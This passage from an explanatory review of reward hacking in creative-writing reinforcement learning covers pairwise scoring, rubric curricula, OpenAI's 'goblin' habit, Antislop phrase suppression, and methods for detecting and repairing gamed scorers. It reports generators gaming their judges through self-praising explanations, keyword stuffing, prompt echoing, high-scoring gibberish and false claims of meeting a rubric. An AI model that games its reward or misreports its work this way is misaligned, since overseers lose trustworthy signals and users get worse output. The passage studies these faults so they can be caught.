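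The retrained reward model failed in the same way. Its score rose during training while the counselling benchmark first improved and then declined. The researchers describe the faults in the new run as mostly different from the old ones. The original reward model had favoured long-winded replies, whereas GLM 5.2 now flagged replies that ended a conversation with a single word, such as "Night."

The new list also contains several old faults under similar names, including stacked questions, repeating the patient's words back to them and over-explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion. So the retraining seems to have failed partly because it didn't fully remove the faults it targeted, and not only because new ones appeared. Pang and colleagues' comparison with whack-a-mole assumes that retraining at least suppresses the targeted faults.

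An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this, because the original reward model agreed with human choices in 78.48% of test pairs and the retrained one in 78.61%. Those pairs come from a fixed set of replies, while a generator in training keeps producing replies unlike them. It is unknown whether retraining would work better for stories. A story can go wrong in many more ways than a counsellor's reply, which may make the repair harder.

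### Explanations added to the text

Jia and colleagues also compared two training runs from the same starting point, but they changed the scorer instead of adding penalties to it. Their generator, Qwen3-32B-Base, had not previously been trained to follow instructions. The tasks were in Chinese and ranged from literary writing to greeting cards and text messages, so the results cover more than short stories.

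One run used GRPO with a conventional reward model that gives each text a single number. The other used the reward model that compares two texts and writes a critique before scoring them. For each request, the training method picks one of the generator's own texts at random as a temporary reference, $y_{\text{ref}}$. Every text in the group then gets

$$A_i=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } s(y_i)>s(y_{\text{ref}})\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

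where $s$ is the score from the comparison. The method drops a group if the reference makes the verdicts too one-sided. With 16 texts, a split of 13 to 3 is enough.

This limits how much the generator can gain from a text that the scorer badly overrates. Suppose eight texts score 4, seven score 5 and one uses a trick to score 10. Under standard GRPO, the text with the trick has an advantage of 3.6, while those that score 5 get only 0.1 each. Under the pairwise method, if the reference is one of the texts that score 4, the trick is still rewarded, but the text that uses it gets 1, the same as each text that scores 5.

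The researchers measured how much explanation and self-praise each generator added to its work. The table includes an in-house model that they trained on example answers, without reinforcement learning.

| Generator | Mean length of response | Mean length of explanation | Explanation as a share of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-number reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Pairwise method | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
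| Trained on examples only | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The paper gives no unit for these lengths, which could be in Chinese characters or tokens rather than English words. The shares don't depend on the unit, but they are correct only if the length of a response includes its explanation. If it does, explanations account for 359 of the 580 units by which the first generator's responses were longer than the second's, and longer writing accounts for the other 221.

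The model trained only on examples also wrote explanations, so some of them are a habit picked up from its data rather than gaming. The paper has no figure for Qwen3-32B-Base before training, which would show whether the single-number reward model added explanations or the pairwise method removed them. The two runs also differed in scorer and training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

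The published examples of these explanations come from another pair of runs, which started from the in-house model. One user asked for a farewell card for a cat of 15 years that would show their deep feeling for each other. The generator trained on the single-number reward model wrote four versions, followed by a list of design notes. According to the first note, the card stresses the 15 years to strengthen the deep feeling of long companionship. This is both self-assessment text and prompt echoing, since the generator claims success in the words of the request. The generator trained with the pairwise method wrote a single poem but also added design notes.

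The contrast is clearer in an example where the user wanted a message built on food metaphors to comfort a friend after a breakup. The pairwise generator wrote only the message. The other generator added a heading that called the message emotionally intelligent, and ended with an analysis of how well the metaphors balanced empathy with respect for boundaries. The user can delete these additions, so they do little harm there. They do more harm to training if the scorer rewards them, because the generator can then earn points without improving the message.

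The single-number run had a more serious problem. Early on, Jia and colleagues noticed responses that had turned into largely unreadable gibberish. Yet the trained generator scored 8.87 on the public benchmark WritingBench, higher than any other model in the comparison, including the chat version of the same Qwen model. On the team's own test set it scored 2.83, against 3.84 for the pairwise method. Wang, Hao and colleagues also used WritingBench to measure the damage from planted bonuses, so their scores might not have shown damage of this kind.

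The scorer for the team's own test set is a reward model trained on human preferences for the same 211 requests. They report that it agrees closely with human judgement. People also compared some texts directly, though not those from the two runs in the table. On 166 requests, they preferred the pairwise method 28 times and the single-number reward model 18 times, and called the other 120 ties. Both generators in that comparison started from the in-house model. If readers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five, so this is weak evidence that they notice the difference.

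On a creative-writing test, the pairwise scorer picked the text that people preferred in 57.5% of pairs, compared with 64.7% for the single-number reward model. The researchers had to stop training it early and used far less data. As with the retrained reward model for counselling, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was a poor guide to how well the scorer would hold up in training.

### One criterion at a time

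*Rubric Curriculum RL* uses rubrics instead of a reward model. Its comparison run took a standard approach, in which an LLM judge reads each story and scores it from 0 to 1 against a whole rubric. The generator was Qwen3-4B, a small model that already followed instructions. The reward rose almost to its maximum. The win rate against the untrained model stopped improving after a few hundred steps but did not collapse, and GPT-5.2 still preferred the trained model's stories in 57.5% of comparisons. The fixed rubric therefore produced a small gain, whereas training with LitBench's reward model led to a clear decline on its benchmark.

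In the new method, a frozen copy of the untrained generator compares the stories in each group two at a time. It considers one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. A story's reward on criterion $m$ is the share of the other stories that it beats:

$$R^{(m)}(y_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb 1\big[y_i\succ_m y_j\big]$$

Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half of the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. By the end, following the prompt counts for about 4% of the reward. Each group of eight stories has 28 pairs, so comparing every pair on all 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt. Giving each story a single score would take eight evaluations.

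The schedule comes from an experiment that shows gaming fairly directly, in which researchers trained models on one criterion each for 200 steps. The models kept improving on their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. A criterion such as character development surely belongs in a rubric for good writing, but it stops being a good guide to overall quality once a model has been trained on it for long enough. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

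The paper's theory describes when a judge's comparisons can improve a generator. Draw two stories for the same prompt and let the judge pick one. The expected gain in quality over taking a story at random is

$$\text{Gap}=\mu\,\nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between two such stories. The other factor, $\nu$, is the judge's chance of picking the better story minus one half, averaged with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. If two stories differ by 2 points on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. For a small training step, quality improves in proportion to this gap.

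Training can therefore stall because the stories have become equally good, or because the judge can no longer tell which ones are better. Training makes the stories worse if $\nu$ is negative. For example, if the generator moves towards stories that exploit the judge's errors and the judge then picks the better story only 40% of the time, the gap becomes −0.2. This is the covariance argument applied to comparisons. A shared theme doesn't by itself make $\mu$ small, since a hundred stories about galactic empires can still differ widely in quality.

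With win rates as rewards, one story can only gain what another loses, so the average reward in every group is one half, however good the stories are. The researchers count this as a strength, because the generator can't push the average up. But it also removes the usual warning sign of gaming, a score that rises while a benchmark stays flat. The average reward stays at one half even if the generator is steadily adding some feature that the judge wrongly prefers.

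Training on the fixed rubric raised the paper's n-gram repetition score by 18%, while the new method cut it by 35%. None of the thirteen criteria mentions repeated wording, though those on style and originality might discourage it indirectly. The paper gives these scores for only three models, so they don't show whether the comparisons or the gradual introduction of criteria reduced repetition. It also gives no score for human stories, so it is hard to say how much repetition is too much.

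Some stories from the fixed-rubric run also contained non-English tokens. In one, a sentence about how long a woman has covered small-town oddities has a stray token in place of the length of time. The researchers call this reward hacking, but the tokens may have spread by accident because the judge didn't penalise them. Pang and colleagues found a similar problem with repetition, which BLEURT failed to penalise. Replacing the token with an English word and scoring the story again would show whether the token raised the score.

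The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In each case GPT-5.2 compared the trained model's stories with the untrained model's.

| Training | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, one score per story | 57.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, one score per story | 55.7% |
| Fixed rubric, stories compared in pairs | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, stories compared in pairs | 73.9% |
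| The same, with a KL penalty | 50.5% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from comparing stories in pairs. Adding criteria gradually made no clear difference by itself. Combined with the comparisons, it added four points, which could easily be chance, since each win rate is based on 40 pairs of stories that GPT-5.2 judged seven times each. The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter much either, since three random orders did at least as well as the planned one, which began with the basics and ended with originality. Adding a KL penalty eliminated the improvement, which can happen because the penalty discourages every kind of change.

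Three models, including GPT-5.2, graded the stories on the creative-writing benchmark that Baldo and colleagues used. In direct comparisons, all three preferred the new method's stories to the untrained model's. When they scored stories one by one with a rubric, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 still gave the new method higher scores, but Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 40.0 and the untrained model 40.8. A designer who used only Claude's rubric scores would have concluded that the training had made the stories slightly worse.

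*Rubric Curriculum RL* has the strongest human evidence of the three studies. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote each story, and they preferred the new method's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. They showed no significant preference for longer stories. Their agreement was moderate, as is usual for fiction. But they read no stories from the fixed-rubric run, so the finding that the new method beats a fixed rubric depends on judgments by language models, chiefly GPT-5.2, which chose the new method's stories in 71.4% of direct comparisons.

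## Word habits in deployed chat models

The researchers in these training runs could look up the reward for every story, but people who use a chatbot see only its answers. If a word starts turning up unusually often, they can count it but can't check whether anything in training rewarded it. In April 2026, OpenAI published a case involving the word "goblin" in which it had both the counts and the rewards.

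### OpenAI's goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear signs of the habit came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time. Gizmodo reports that by March 2026, when GPT-5.4 came out, some users were complaining that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation".

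A second investigation found that many of the goblins came from the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting whose instructions told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses shared the remaining 33.3%, so the number of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it:

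$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx\frac{26.7}{0.34}\approx 78$$

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. This is only partly convincing, because a trend for goblin jokes would also show up most when a model is instructed to use playful language. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk about fantasy games more than other users do.

The rewards provide better evidence. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest that fits is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way,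 at least 16 of 21 would favour them about one time in 75. The team looked at several reward signals, so one may stand out by luck, but the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses had already pointed to this one.

The comparison is still weaker evidence than the removal test, because two outputs for the same task differ in more than one word. A playful answer is more likely both to contain a goblin and to deserve a high score for playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "glitch" and scoring the answer again would show how much the word itself added to the score. OpenAI doesn't report how large the difference in reward was, or whether the scorer was an LLM judge, a reward model or something else.

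### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common under those instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples generated without the instructions. The formula for the penalised optimum doesn't predict this because it treats each request separately, so responses to requests with no bonus stay the same. A real generator uses the same weights for every request, so a habit it learns in one setting can appear in others.

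The equal growth also suggests that this training did not create the 78-fold difference. If Nerdy responses had 78 goblins per 10,000 and other responses had one, tripling both would give 234 and three, which is still a 78-fold difference. Much of the difference probably comes from the instructions themselves.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit from one model to the next. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful outputs happen to contain a goblin. Goblins then become more common in the model's *rollouts*, the texts it writes during reinforcement learning. The company reuses some of these as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. The model is then even more likely to write about goblins, whatever personality the user has chosen.

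Two observations support this account. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and GPT-5.5 mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. Retraining the model without those examples would distinguish the effect of the data from that of the reward, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

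OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Retiring it should have removed about two thirds of the mentions even if the model itself hadn't changed, so the fall is little evidence that the habit had weakened. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. It gives no goblin counts for a model trained after these changes.

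For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI instead added an instruction to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures. Wired revealed the instruction, as Roth reports in *OpenAI talks about not talking about goblins*. An instruction like this can hide a habit quickly, but the habit remains in the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that lets users start Codex without the instruction.

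### Goblins and the definition of keyword stuffing

The goblins can count as keyword stuffing even though nobody asked for them, because keyword stuffing requires only that the words be associated with a requested tone. People who chose Nerdy had requested a playful tone, and "goblin" suggests playfulness much as "sorrow" suggests sadness when a user asks for a melancholic haiku.

A goblin in a Nerdy response was keyword stuffing if it replaced playfulness rather than providing it. Comparing a software bug to a small goblin hiding in the wiring may be the kind of joke the user wanted, and OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. But few users would want the same joke in conversation after conversation. Like "galactic" in the stories by Baldo and colleagues, the word is hard to object to until someone has read many outputs.

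In responses without the Nerdy personality, the user hadn't requested the tone and, according to OpenAI, the Nerdy reward did not apply. Goblins in those responses are a side effect of what the model learned where mentioning them was rewarded, so they don't count as gaming under the definition used here. An engineer who tested only ordinary requests could therefore find plenty of goblins but no reward that favoured them.

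A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter that removed every animal would have removed those mentions too.

### GPT-5's literary prose

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, Christoph Heilig, who later tested how GPT models rate nonsense, argued that the model's literary prose was often incoherent. He claimed that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write text that other language models would rate highly instead of text that people would find coherent. If he is right, GPT-5 learned to write whole sentences that language models rate as literary but that mean very little, a much broader fault than overusing one animal or adjective.

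Impressions of the prose differed. One person who asked GPT-5 for dark science fiction found some of its sentences "eerily perfect" but said it more often produced similes that were off or plainly bad. In the passage they quoted, the narrator talks back to a machine and feels "like an insect yelling at a microscope". A reader could object that a microscope can't hear, or could defend the image because the insect is small, under observation and unlikely to get an answer. A few quotations are not enough to show that GPT-5's prose is worse than that of earlier models.

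Heilig's explanation has some indirect support. His tests suggest that GPT models overrate pseudo-literary nonsense, and training a generator against such a judge would reward it for writing more of that nonsense. He also told AFP, in the story The Star published, that such effects could pass through several versions as companies use models to judge each other's work. He says he found signs of this in his own testing.

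The alternative is that generators and judges share a taste without either having trained against the other. Both learned from large amounts of similar text, so a phrase that seems literary to one may well seem literary to the other. Claude, a model from the rival company Anthropic, reportedly admired GPT-5's prose too. OpenAI is unlikely to have used Claude as its main judge, so Claude's approval fits a shared taste at least as well as it fits Heilig's account. (Tricks that work on one judge may also work on another, so it doesn't rule his account out.)

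OpenAI could test this directly by replacing the odd similes that GPT-5 wrote during training with plain ones and comparing the rewards. It has not published the details of how it trained GPT-5 to write fiction, so the cause remains unproven. The goblin case makes Heilig's suspicion somewhat more plausible, since it shows that a style reward at OpenAI did favour an unintended verbal habit. But that reward was for a chatty personality, and a goblin metaphor is usually easy to understand.

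### Measuring overused phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had language models write 2,000 texts each from creative-writing prompts posted on Reddit. They divided the frequency of every word and short phrase in each model's output by its frequency in human text, a ratio much like the lift measure defined earlier. The phrases leave out common words, so "heart hammered ribs" includes "his heart hammered against his ribs". These are some of the highest ratios for gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google.

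| Word or phrase | Times the human frequency |
|---|---|
| Elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| stammered | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| said voice devoid | 693 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

Elara is a character's name, and a story about her will repeat it, so the ratio alone can't show how many readers would come across the name. Suppose human text contains it once per 100 million words. A ratio of 85,513 then means about one Elara per 1,170 words. If stories are 1,000 words long and each story about Elara uses her name 20 times, only about one story in 23 would need to be about her to produce that rate. The true figures may be quite different. The share of stories containing the name, a measure Prime Intellect reported for its planted keywords, would be more useful.

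The ratios also depend on the baseline text. For single words, Paech and colleagues used wordfreq, a database of word frequencies in general text such as news, subtitles and encyclopedia articles. "Stammered" is much more common in fiction than in encyclopedias, so some of its ratio probably reflects that difference. The phrase ratios are more trustworthy because their baseline is creative writing from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, though many of those books are over a century old. A ratio above 1,000 would be hard to explain by the choice of baseline alone.

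Some models used the construction "it's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people do. Overused phrases were similar within a family of models but differed between families, so a list made for one model would be a poor guide to a model from another family.

### Suppressing a phrase

Paech and colleagues also built a way to stop a habit without knowing its cause. The simplest approach would be to forbid the first token of every unwanted word, but this would block many other words too. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", forbidding "cat" also forbids every other word that starts with that token.

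Their *Antislop Sampler* waits until the whole unwanted phrase has appeared, returns to where it began, and lowers the probability of its first token from $p$ to

$$p\cdot10^{-10s}$$

The setting $s$ ranges from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a ban). The model then chooses again, considering only tokens with at least a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. If it picks the same token again, the sampler keeps the phrase.

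This helps when the user needs the forbidden word. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, $s$ is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. In the paper's example, the word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, while the next best candidate, "mural", has 0.0005. That is about 5% of the reduced probability of "tapestry", below a cut-off of 10%, so the model still writes "tapestry". With $s$ at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary writing and still allowed them when a prompt explicitly required them.

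At full strength, the method removed all the listed phrases, but going back so often cut generation speed by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000. The researchers therefore also trained the model to avoid the phrases. Each training example stops just before an unwanted phrase, such as after "Once upon a time, Princess". The training makes "Elara" less probable and several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", more probable. Once an alternative leads by a set margin, it no longer contributes to this adjustment, and a further penalty keeps the rest of the vocabulary close to its original probabilities.

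The next table compares this method, called FTPO, with DPO, a standard way of training on preferred and rejected examples. The results are all for gemma-3-12b. In the long-form test, the model is asked for stories of about 30,000 tokens.

| Training | Phrases on the list | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality (0–100) | Long-form writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 |
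| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

FTPO clearly did less damage than DPO, apparently because of its limits on training. In another run, removing the margin rule raised the reduction in banned phrases to 98% but lowered writing quality to 19.6. A designer who counted only banned phrases would have chosen this version despite the severe damage to the model.

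However, the quality scores came from language models, with GPT-5 grading writing quality and Claude Sonnet 4 grading the long stories. If GPT-5 favors pseudo-literary prose, it may not detect when a model replaces one cliché with another. The rubric focused on coherence, formatting and repetition, so GPT-5 was probably better at detecting broken models than dull writing. Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the measurements.

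The reduction also counts only the phrases on the list, so a model could switch to an unlisted name, such as Freya, and use it in story after story without affecting the figure. A separate measure of vocabulary stayed between 95% and 101% of its original level in the gemma-3-12b models trained with FTPO. This suggests they did not become much more repetitive overall, but such a measure can easily miss a single overused name.

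### Rival explanations

*Antislop* measures overuse but doesn't identify its cause. Possible causes include a reward used in training and the training data itself. A model that simply imitated human writing should use "heart hammered" about as often as people do. Imitation can explain why the phrase appears in a model's output, but not why it appears 1,000 times as often, unless the relevant training texts are very different from the baseline.

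Something must therefore narrow the model's choices, plausibly the training that follows the imitation stage. Paech and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made outputs less varied than supervised training did, and another study in which just formatting the prompt as a chat reduced variety. Suppose a model would name one princess in twenty Elara. If later training makes its most likely choices even more likely, most of its princesses could end up with that name, even if no scorer particularly liked it. Decoding can reduce variety further by choosing the more probable tokens too often.

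People's preferences may also be responsible. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) compared ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition, each about 500 words long, with ten that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers who didn't know where the stories came from recognised GPT-4o's as kitschy, even when they liked them better than the human ones. If the people who supply training preferences feel the same way, a reward model that correctly predicts their choices could learn to favour trembling voices and hammering hearts. Those people also see only two texts at a time, so they can't mark a phrase down for recurring across stories. Ten pairs of stories can't show how much of any model's vocabulary comes from such choices.

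The third possible cause is fine-tuning on text written by models, as in the later steps of OpenAI's loop. Once a phrase is common in one model's output, training on that output can pass the phrase to a model that was never trained with the original reward. Models that share data would then have similar habits. Paech and colleagues found similar habits within model families, but members of a family may also share a reward or a training procedure, either of which could explain the pattern.

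*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also finds consistent patterns in the phrases that models use, and argues that style and meaning cannot be cleanly separated. Longer phrases carry content, so a model with a narrow stock of them may, in extreme cases, be unable to express certain ideas. Like the ratios for gemma-3-12b, these patterns come from finished text and don't show which stage of training produced them.

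Outsiders can sometimes narrow down which stage of training produced a word habit. If a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after chat training, anyone can give both versions the same story openings and compare how often they name a character Elara. A large increase would be evidence that the habit came from chat training, but it wouldn't show which reward or examples were responsible.

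Outsiders have less evidence to examine with a closed model such as GPT-5.4. They could have sent the same requests with and without the Nerdy personality and found that goblins were concentrated in the Nerdy responses. On 28 April 2026, the day before OpenAI published its explanation, the business professor Ethan Mollick inferred from the Codex instruction that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* recounts. But a playful prompt or a faulty reward could have produced either clue. Connecting the goblins to a reward required comparing scores for outputs from the same task, following the word through training and searching the fine-tuning data, and only OpenAI had access to those records.

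## Trials of ways to detect the patterns and repair the scorer

A developer who has the rewards and the training texts still has to decide what to count. Each of the usual checks misses at least one of the three patterns, and most repairs to the scorer also penalise some good writing.

### Detection

The cheapest check compares the trained generator's vocabulary with the untrained one's. Both answer the same requests with the same decoding settings, and a program counts how many texts contain each word. If $a_w$ texts from the trained generator contain the word $w$, and $b_w$ from the untrained one do, then

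$$\text{change}(w)=\frac{a_w+1}{b_w+1}$$

The added ones prevent division by zero. If "galactic" appears in 3 of 500 stories before training and in 480 afterwards, its change is about 120. This detects keyword stuffing as long as the stuffed words stay the same from text to text. It misses repetition within a poem, because seventeen uses of "tears" count once, and it mostly misses echoing. If 1,000 requests use 500 different style labels and the generator copies the label every time, each label appears in only about two more poems, although all 1,000 contain an echo.

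Comparing the echo measure with its value for the untrained generator detects those copies but misses repetition, paraphrased echoes and stuffed words that don't come from the request.

Length can distort measures of copying. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a generator to summarise Reddit posts and measured the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both the post and the summary, with gaps allowed. The length of this sequence doubled during training, which they interpret as more copying. But the summaries also doubled in length, and a longer summary will share a longer sequence of this kind with almost any text. So the proportion of each summary that was copied may hardly have changed.

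A developer can also measure the overlap between texts written for different requests. This reveals templates and shared plots, but misses echoing for the same reason the word counts do. It also misses repetition if each text repeats a different word.

Comparing the training score with a held-out measure can reveal gaming without anyone having to guess the pattern in advance. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The researchers point out that a constant bias in a judge would shift all its scores but couldn't make them start to fall, though they acknowledge that a bias that changes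 as the answers change could.

Such a divergence shows that something has gone wrong, but not which of the three patterns is responsible. Comparing the scorers also misses any pattern that both reward, such as stuffing the text with rare words.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the generator's prompt, sample ten answers to each request, and compare how probable the generator finds those answers with and without the rubric:

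$$\Delta=\text{average per token of }\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative. As it approaches zero, what the generator writes without the rubric becomes more like what it would write after reading the rubric. In four runs on medicine and science, $\Delta$ closely followed the score from a panel of three stronger judges (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. $\Delta$ might work less well for poems, because a generator that reads "conveys melancholy" in a rubric may respond by using the word "melancholy", and $\Delta$ could then keep rising as keyword stuffing spreads.

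Reading samples is the best way to find a fault nobody has thought of, but a small sample can miss one. If a trick appears in 5% of poems, someone who reads 20 has a 36% chance of missing it. Habits such as "galactic" take even more reading to notice. It helps to read the highest-scoring texts first, or to use a language model to compare early and late outputs, as CHERRL's detection agent does.

### Penalties on repetition and length

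A designer who finds repetition can subtract points for it. A plain penalty would also hit refrains, so it's better to penalise only the excess over what the requested form needs:

$$R=r-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \text{rep}(y)-\text{rep}_{\text{form}}\big)$$

If $\text{rep}(y)$ is the share of repeated lines and $\lambda=5$, a villanelle loses 1.6 points for its six returning lines when there is no allowance for form, but nothing when the allowance is 32%. The allowance should depend on the requested form, since otherwise the generator could get it by writing villanelles for people who wanted something else.

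The closest thing to a test in verse is the rap-lyrics experiment by Ogawa and Kawahara. Its penalty covered only line endings, but the collapsed outputs repeated syllables within lines. Lowering the probability of already-used words during decoding would hide such loops without changing what the scorer rewards.

Length penalties have a similar drawback. A ballad with five four-line verses and a four-line chorus after each has 40 lines, of which 16 are repeats. If the scorer deducts points for length, the repeated choruses are the easiest lines to cut, because removing them loses no information.

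A length penalty can also do harm when training already makes outputs shorter. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summaries grew longer when they trained for general quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when they trained for factual consistency. Penalising length would have made the second problem worse.

### A stronger KL penalty

Raising the KL penalty doesn't require a list of known faults, but it can restrain good changes more than bad ones. In the theory section's example, where both features earned the same bonus, training raised a mood word from 5% of poems to 89% and a telling detail from 0.01% to 1.5%. Doubling the penalty coefficient $\beta$ would reduce those figures to 39% and 0.12%, making the mood word less than half as common and the telling detail about a twelfth as common.

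The experiments also give little reason to rely on this penalty alone. Increasing it didn't fix the repetition that Pang and colleagues found in translations, and adding one to *Rubric Curriculum RL* eliminated the improvement in its stories. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that the penalty doesn't correct the scorer's errors, and recommend using it alongside better scorers.

### Several scorers combined

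If scorers make different mistakes, combining them should cancel some of the errors. Suppose three reward models give the tears haiku 9, 2 and 1, and the coat haiku 5, 6 and 7. The tears haiku scores higher on the first model alone, but the coat haiku has the higher average (6 against 4) and the higher median (6 against 2). Subtracting the standard deviation from the average is more cautious, and gives 0.4 for the tears haiku and 5.2 for the coat haiku.

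Taking the median of scores from several Bradley-Terry reward models can be misleading. Only the differences between scores matter in each model, so two models' scores may not be on the same scale. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

One study combined reward models in ensembles of five and tested them on Reddit summaries, an assistant's replies, and news summaries scored for factual consistency. In the first kind of ensemble, the five models shared the same initial training on general text and differed only in their later training on preferences. In the second, each model also had its own initial training, with a different random seed. When reward models were used to pick the best Reddit summary from a set of candidates, a larger evaluator rated the pick above an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time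 with a single reward model, 87.3% with the first kind of ensemble and 90% with the second.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test. The evaluator's score sometimes fell while the training score rose, most often with single scorers and least often with separately trained ones. However, the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the scorers. Evaluation with a language model that hadn't been trained on that data revealed more cases where further training made the outputs worse.

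Ensembles also did not correct errors that all their members shared. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, but after training with the ensemble, about half of the generator's replies were. Summaries still doubled in length with the ensemble. The researchers explain that a generator can move so far from the training data that every scorer makes the same error, and their agreement is then mistaken for confidence.

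Five LLM judges that all favor literary nonsense would probably fail in the same way. A cautious combination, which deducts points when scorers disagree, could also be unfair to unusual poems, because original work may well divide scorers as it divides readers. Running five scorers also takes a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes variants that need less, in which the scorers share most of their network or researchers average their weights into one model, but sharing more may leave less of the diversity that made the ensemble useful.

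### Criteria against praise and self-explanation

Text in which a response assesses itself is easier to target, because a rubric can ban it. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) reports that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K2, had the model score pairs of its own responses against rubrics. DigitalOcean says the method is for subjective tasks such as creative writing, and lists "no initial praise" and "no justification" among the rules. If the judge applies these rules, a response gains nothing by explaining its own merits. But K2 judged its own work, so it may have missed the same flaws when judging as it did when writing.

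Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, examined outputs with abnormally high rewards from early training runs, sorted the recurring tricks into types, and used these to write a separate rubric for later runs. A text that fails a critical criterion of this kind can lose all the points it earns elsewhere. The researchers also reduce the reward for continued improvement on any one criterion, so a generator can't make up for weak work on the others by excelling at one.

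They report that the defence allowed longer and more stable training. Their model's score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 77.82 to 81.89, but that gain comes from the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show how much the defence contributed. One of their style rubrics is for plain, unpolished narrative and explicitly permits "restrained, authentic repetition", a sensible way to protect refrains. The published example in that style is nonetheless titled "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back".

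A judge may still believe a false claim. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that responses in one rubric-based training run increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had requested. The researchers found such responses by searching for typical phrases, then regraded them with a judge that had to quote supporting text. Requiring quotes should stop a generator from earning points just by declaring its haiku melancholic. It's much less useful against keyword stuffing, because a judge can quote "melancholy rain" as evidence of melancholy.

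A crude ban on explanation would do slight harm to fiction. It would penalise *Tristram Shandy*, for example, because the narrator constantly explains how he is telling his story. For most requests, designers can avoid this by having the generator mark where the work begins and ends, and sending only the marked part to the judge.

### What rubrics leave out

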